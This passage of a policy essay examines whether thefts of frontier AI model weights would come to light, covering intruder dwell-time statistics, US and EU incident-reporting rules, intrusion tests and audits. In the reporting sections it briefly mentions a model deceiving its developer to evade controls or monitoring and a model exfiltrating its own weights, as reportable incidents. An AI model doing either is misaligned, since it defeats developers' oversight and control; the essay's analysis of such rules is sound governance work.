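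Each of the four incidents became public because someone outside the developer's control wanted people to know. An intelligence service that steals weights wants to keep the theft secret, because a developer that learns of it may close the way in and warn likely victims. A rival company would also want to avoid a lawsuit. The public record is therefore most likely to miss thefts like these.

A quiet theft can stay hidden because the developer never detects it, or detects it and tells nobody. Even if the thief later does damage, investigators may not trace it to the theft.

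Suppose, for illustration, that developers detect 60% of quiet thefts within a year and the public learns of 30% of those. The public would then hear about 18% of quiet thefts. If there had been five, the chance that the public had heard of none would be 0.82^5, or 37%. By the usual 95% standard, hearing of none would let us rule out only 16 or more thefts. We can therefore conclude little from not having heard of a quiet theft, although this is not evidence that one has happened.

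### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reports each year how long intruders stay in a network before someone discovers them. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, gives a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had got inside a company.

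Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a program that provides lasting hidden access, stayed much longer, 393 days on average. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so a company that discovered such an intruder on day 393 would have lost the records of the first 303 days. It might never learn how the intruder got in or what they copied during that time. The value of a developer's report of "no indication" that anyone took its weights depends on how far back its records go and what they cover.

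In 52% of Mandiant's cases, the victim found the first evidence itself. Outsiders told the victim in 34% of cases, and the attackers did in the other 14%. Attackers who want a ransom have to announce themselves at some point, and in 44% of ransomware cases the victim first learned of the breach from them. Spies have no reason to announce themselves, so a developer that fails to detect one depends on an outsider to notice.

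These figures probably understate the problem, because they cover only intrusions discovered by the end of 2025.

It is less clear how well these figures apply to AI developers. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that high-tech companies were the most frequent targets, at 17% of Mandiant's investigations. AI developers also hold secrets that spies want, so 122 days is a better guide to the threat from states than 14. But the leading developers probably watch their networks more closely than the average victim. OpenAI found the recorder in its conference room within about two days, though the Discord group apparently used Mythos for two weeks without Anthropic noticing.

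Detection also depends on what the intruder wants. Bulk copying is easier to spot than someone reading messages, so a developer might detect a theft of weights well before the typical 122 days and never detect a theft of insights.

Even a few months could be too long for a theft to go undetected. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, about a third of the 122 days a typical spy goes unnoticed. If open-weight models lag by 6.5 months, a thief who took a model on the day of its release and went undetected for 122 days would have used up about 60% of its advantage over them.

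### What developers must report

OpenAI told neither the public nor the FBI about the 2023 intrusion. Since then, California, New York and the European Union have each written rules on reporting serious AI incidents, but the rules differ on whether a developer must report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reports. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the definition covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" of a frontier model (exfiltration means moving data out of the place where its owner keeps it) only if this "results in death or bodily injury".

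A theft of weights that injures nobody does not meet that condition. The law has a faster, 24-hour rule, but it applies only to a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a terrorist group stole a dangerous model and had not yet used it, the theft would not be a critical safety incident under this part of the definition, so the 24-hour rule would not apply either.

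Three other kinds of event count. The first is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law sets at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from certain things a model does. The second is loss of control of a model, resulting in death or injury. The third, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore have to report that a model obtained its own weights by deception, but not that a person stole them.

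New York's RAISE Act will use the same wording for stolen weights when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* will give developers 72 hours to report an incident to an office in the Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has happened, or has learned enough to reasonably believe that one has.

The legislature originally passed a broader rule. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of the model weights" if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought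 it closer to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the changes. The injury condition is clearer than "increased risk", but it excludes a theft that has not yet hurt anyone, when a warning could do the most good.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks from the most capable models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the code, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that signed. Developers that did not sign must show compliance another way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

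Signatories must report within five days if their model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". The report goes to the European Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The brackets around "self" suggest that the rule covers theft by people as well as escape by the model. A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report, even if nobody was injured.

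A theft that has caused no harm is therefore probably, but not certainly, reportable in the EU. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and under the code, the Act's definitions prevail over the code's own. A developer could argue that a theft with no such consequences yet is not a serious incident. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves open.

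| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | AI Act rules from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting stolen weights | 15 days | 72 hours | Five days |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
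| Must a developer report a theft that injures nobody? | No | No | Probably |

The EU dates come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In November 2025, the Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025).

None of the four incidents from 2023 to 2025 would have met the conditions in the two American states' laws. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest LLaMA took about 5.5 × 10^23, roughly 1/180 of that threshold. This figure uses the standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each of the model's 1.4 trillion training tokens (pieces of text). OpenAI's intruder took insights rather than weights, and DeepSeek exposed chats and keys.

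Governments may learn of more breaches through these laws without the public record becoming much more complete. Both states exempt developers' reports from their public records laws. California will publish yearly summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028, but only with anonymised and combined figures. The secrecy has a purpose, since a detailed account of a weakness could help the next thief. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends for the same reason that developers describe their defences against insiders in a confidential annex for regulators.

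### Whether a major theft would come out eventually

Someone who trusts the public record might accept all this and still doubt that a major theft could stay hidden for years. A rival that stole a leading model would want to use it, and people would notice the resemblance, as users did with miqu. Governments also spy on each other and sometimes publish what they find. A large operation also involves many people, any of whom may talk.

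A thief who sold access to a stolen model would risk detection, because customers could compare its answers with the original's and the developer could look for a watermark. No such case has come to light, which is decent evidence that nobody has been selling a copy of a leading closed model openly.

It is weaker if the thief uses the model to improve a different one. According to Mandiant, attackers now extract knowledge from other companies' models through "distillation", which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation does not require the weights, so even if a rival's model resembled the original, outsiders would have trouble proving that the weights were stolen.

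Progress by rivals is also hard to interpret. Theft could help explain why open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones, but so could good research. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a rival has stolen a model, and we expect a sudden improvement in 40% of cases with a theft and 30% of cases without one. Seeing an improvement would raise our estimate to only 13%, and not seeing one would lower it to 9%. Rivals' products are a weak test because sudden improvements are common in AI even without theft.

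A government that wanted a model for hacking or weapons research would not need to release a product. If it stole an unreleased model, outsiders would also have no original to compare it with. Investigators of a later attack might work out that the attackers had used AI but be unable to tell whose model it was.

Intelligence agencies could find out, but they often keep quiet to protect their sources. They may warn the developer privately, but that adds nothing to the public record. Even if a theft eventually becomes public, that may be too late, since a stolen model does most of its extra damage in the months before others catch up. The argument gives us some reason to doubt that there have been many large thefts, but little reason to expect to hear about one in time.

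### Paying people to break in

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm first. For security, developers can avoid part of this dilemma by paying skilled people to try to breach their defenses and publishing the results.

Such a test would need to target the weights to be useful here. The company could put a worthless file of the same size behind the same protections, so testers could try to steal it without risking a real model. The report should give the testers' skills, time and budget, what they were not allowed to do, how far they got, and when the defenders noticed. Mandiant already advises companies to measure how long their security teams take to detect and respond to simulated attacks. A developer that did this could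 compare its own figure with the medians of 14 and 122 days.

The testers could match the EU code's description of a serious non-state attacker, which is roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop similar attackers. If teams like this repeatedly failed to take the file from companies with only SL2 protection, that would be strong evidence that ordinary security works against criminals. It would be weaker evidence about states, which can spend far more. If a smaller team succeeded within a few weeks, or the defenders never noticed, that would be strong evidence against ordinary security.

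The company should also announce the tests in advance. If its defences hold half the time and it quietly commissions four tests, it has a 94% chance of getting at least one good result to publish. If it published only the good results, failures would again be missing from the public record, this time because the company had hidden them.

The public results so far fall well short of this. Neither Cathedral nor Hacktron is known to have tried to take model weights. AISI's tests with Zero Energy measured how well models attack a simulated network, so they don't show how well a developer defends a real one.

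A government could also supply the testers. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and used them to develop several options for AI. The strictest would have Congress impose security standards on developers of high-risk models, with inspections and independent government attempts to break in. They rated it highest for security but expected it to cost the industry the most. A milder option would give developers voluntary access to government testers. This would be easier to arrange, but companies could decline, including those with the most to hide.

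### Audits and checks against the security levels

An intrusion test shows what one team managed to do in a limited time. An auditor can examine things the testers did not, including the company's internal list of past breaches. Audits are therefore the most direct way to learn about breaches that a developer detected but did not disclose.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors with access to non-public information check developers' claims about safety and security, including protection against theft. It describes four levels of assurance. The lowest, AAL-1, matches the best current practice, and auditors at that level still rely heavily on what the company tells them. AAL-2 gives auditors more access and a wider view of the company, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Only AAL-4 would let auditors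 rule out significant deception by the company, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

An audit would support the case for ordinary security if the auditor could examine the logs and breach records directly and found that the protections worked and that the company had caught and stopped serious attempts to steal its weights. Unreported thefts or protections that existed only on paper would count against it. Missing logs would leave the question open, but they would be a bad sign at a company that claims nobody has stolen anything. The finding would need regular updates because companies change their systems all the time. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

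There is much more published evidence about what AI developers promise than about what they do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, many of them borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Seven of the 12 got no points for involving internal auditors. These scores cover much more than security, and they caution that a company's written commitments may not match its practice. A company with a vague policy may still have good security, but outsiders will find little in the policy to check.

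RAND's security levels could make the check more specific. An assessor with access to a company's systems could go through the 262 controls for SL3 and publish how many the company had in place. This would show what kind of security the company has, but testing whether it is enough would also require attacking companies whose security level is known. If companies that fully met SL2 kept their weights safe from serious attackers, ordinary security would look much better. If the attackers stole the weights anyway, a failure to follow good practice could not explain the theft.

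The EU code takes a small step in this direction. Signatories must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers their protections should stop, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. They must also describe their security measures to the AI Office, but may remove sensitive details from the versions they publish. The European Commission accepted that signatories might need time to put the cybersecurity measures in place.

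For now, the public has only outside ratings, including the one Anthropic disputes because RAND had not seen its internal systems. If that rating is too low, Anthropic could let independent assessors examine those systems and publish a new rating.
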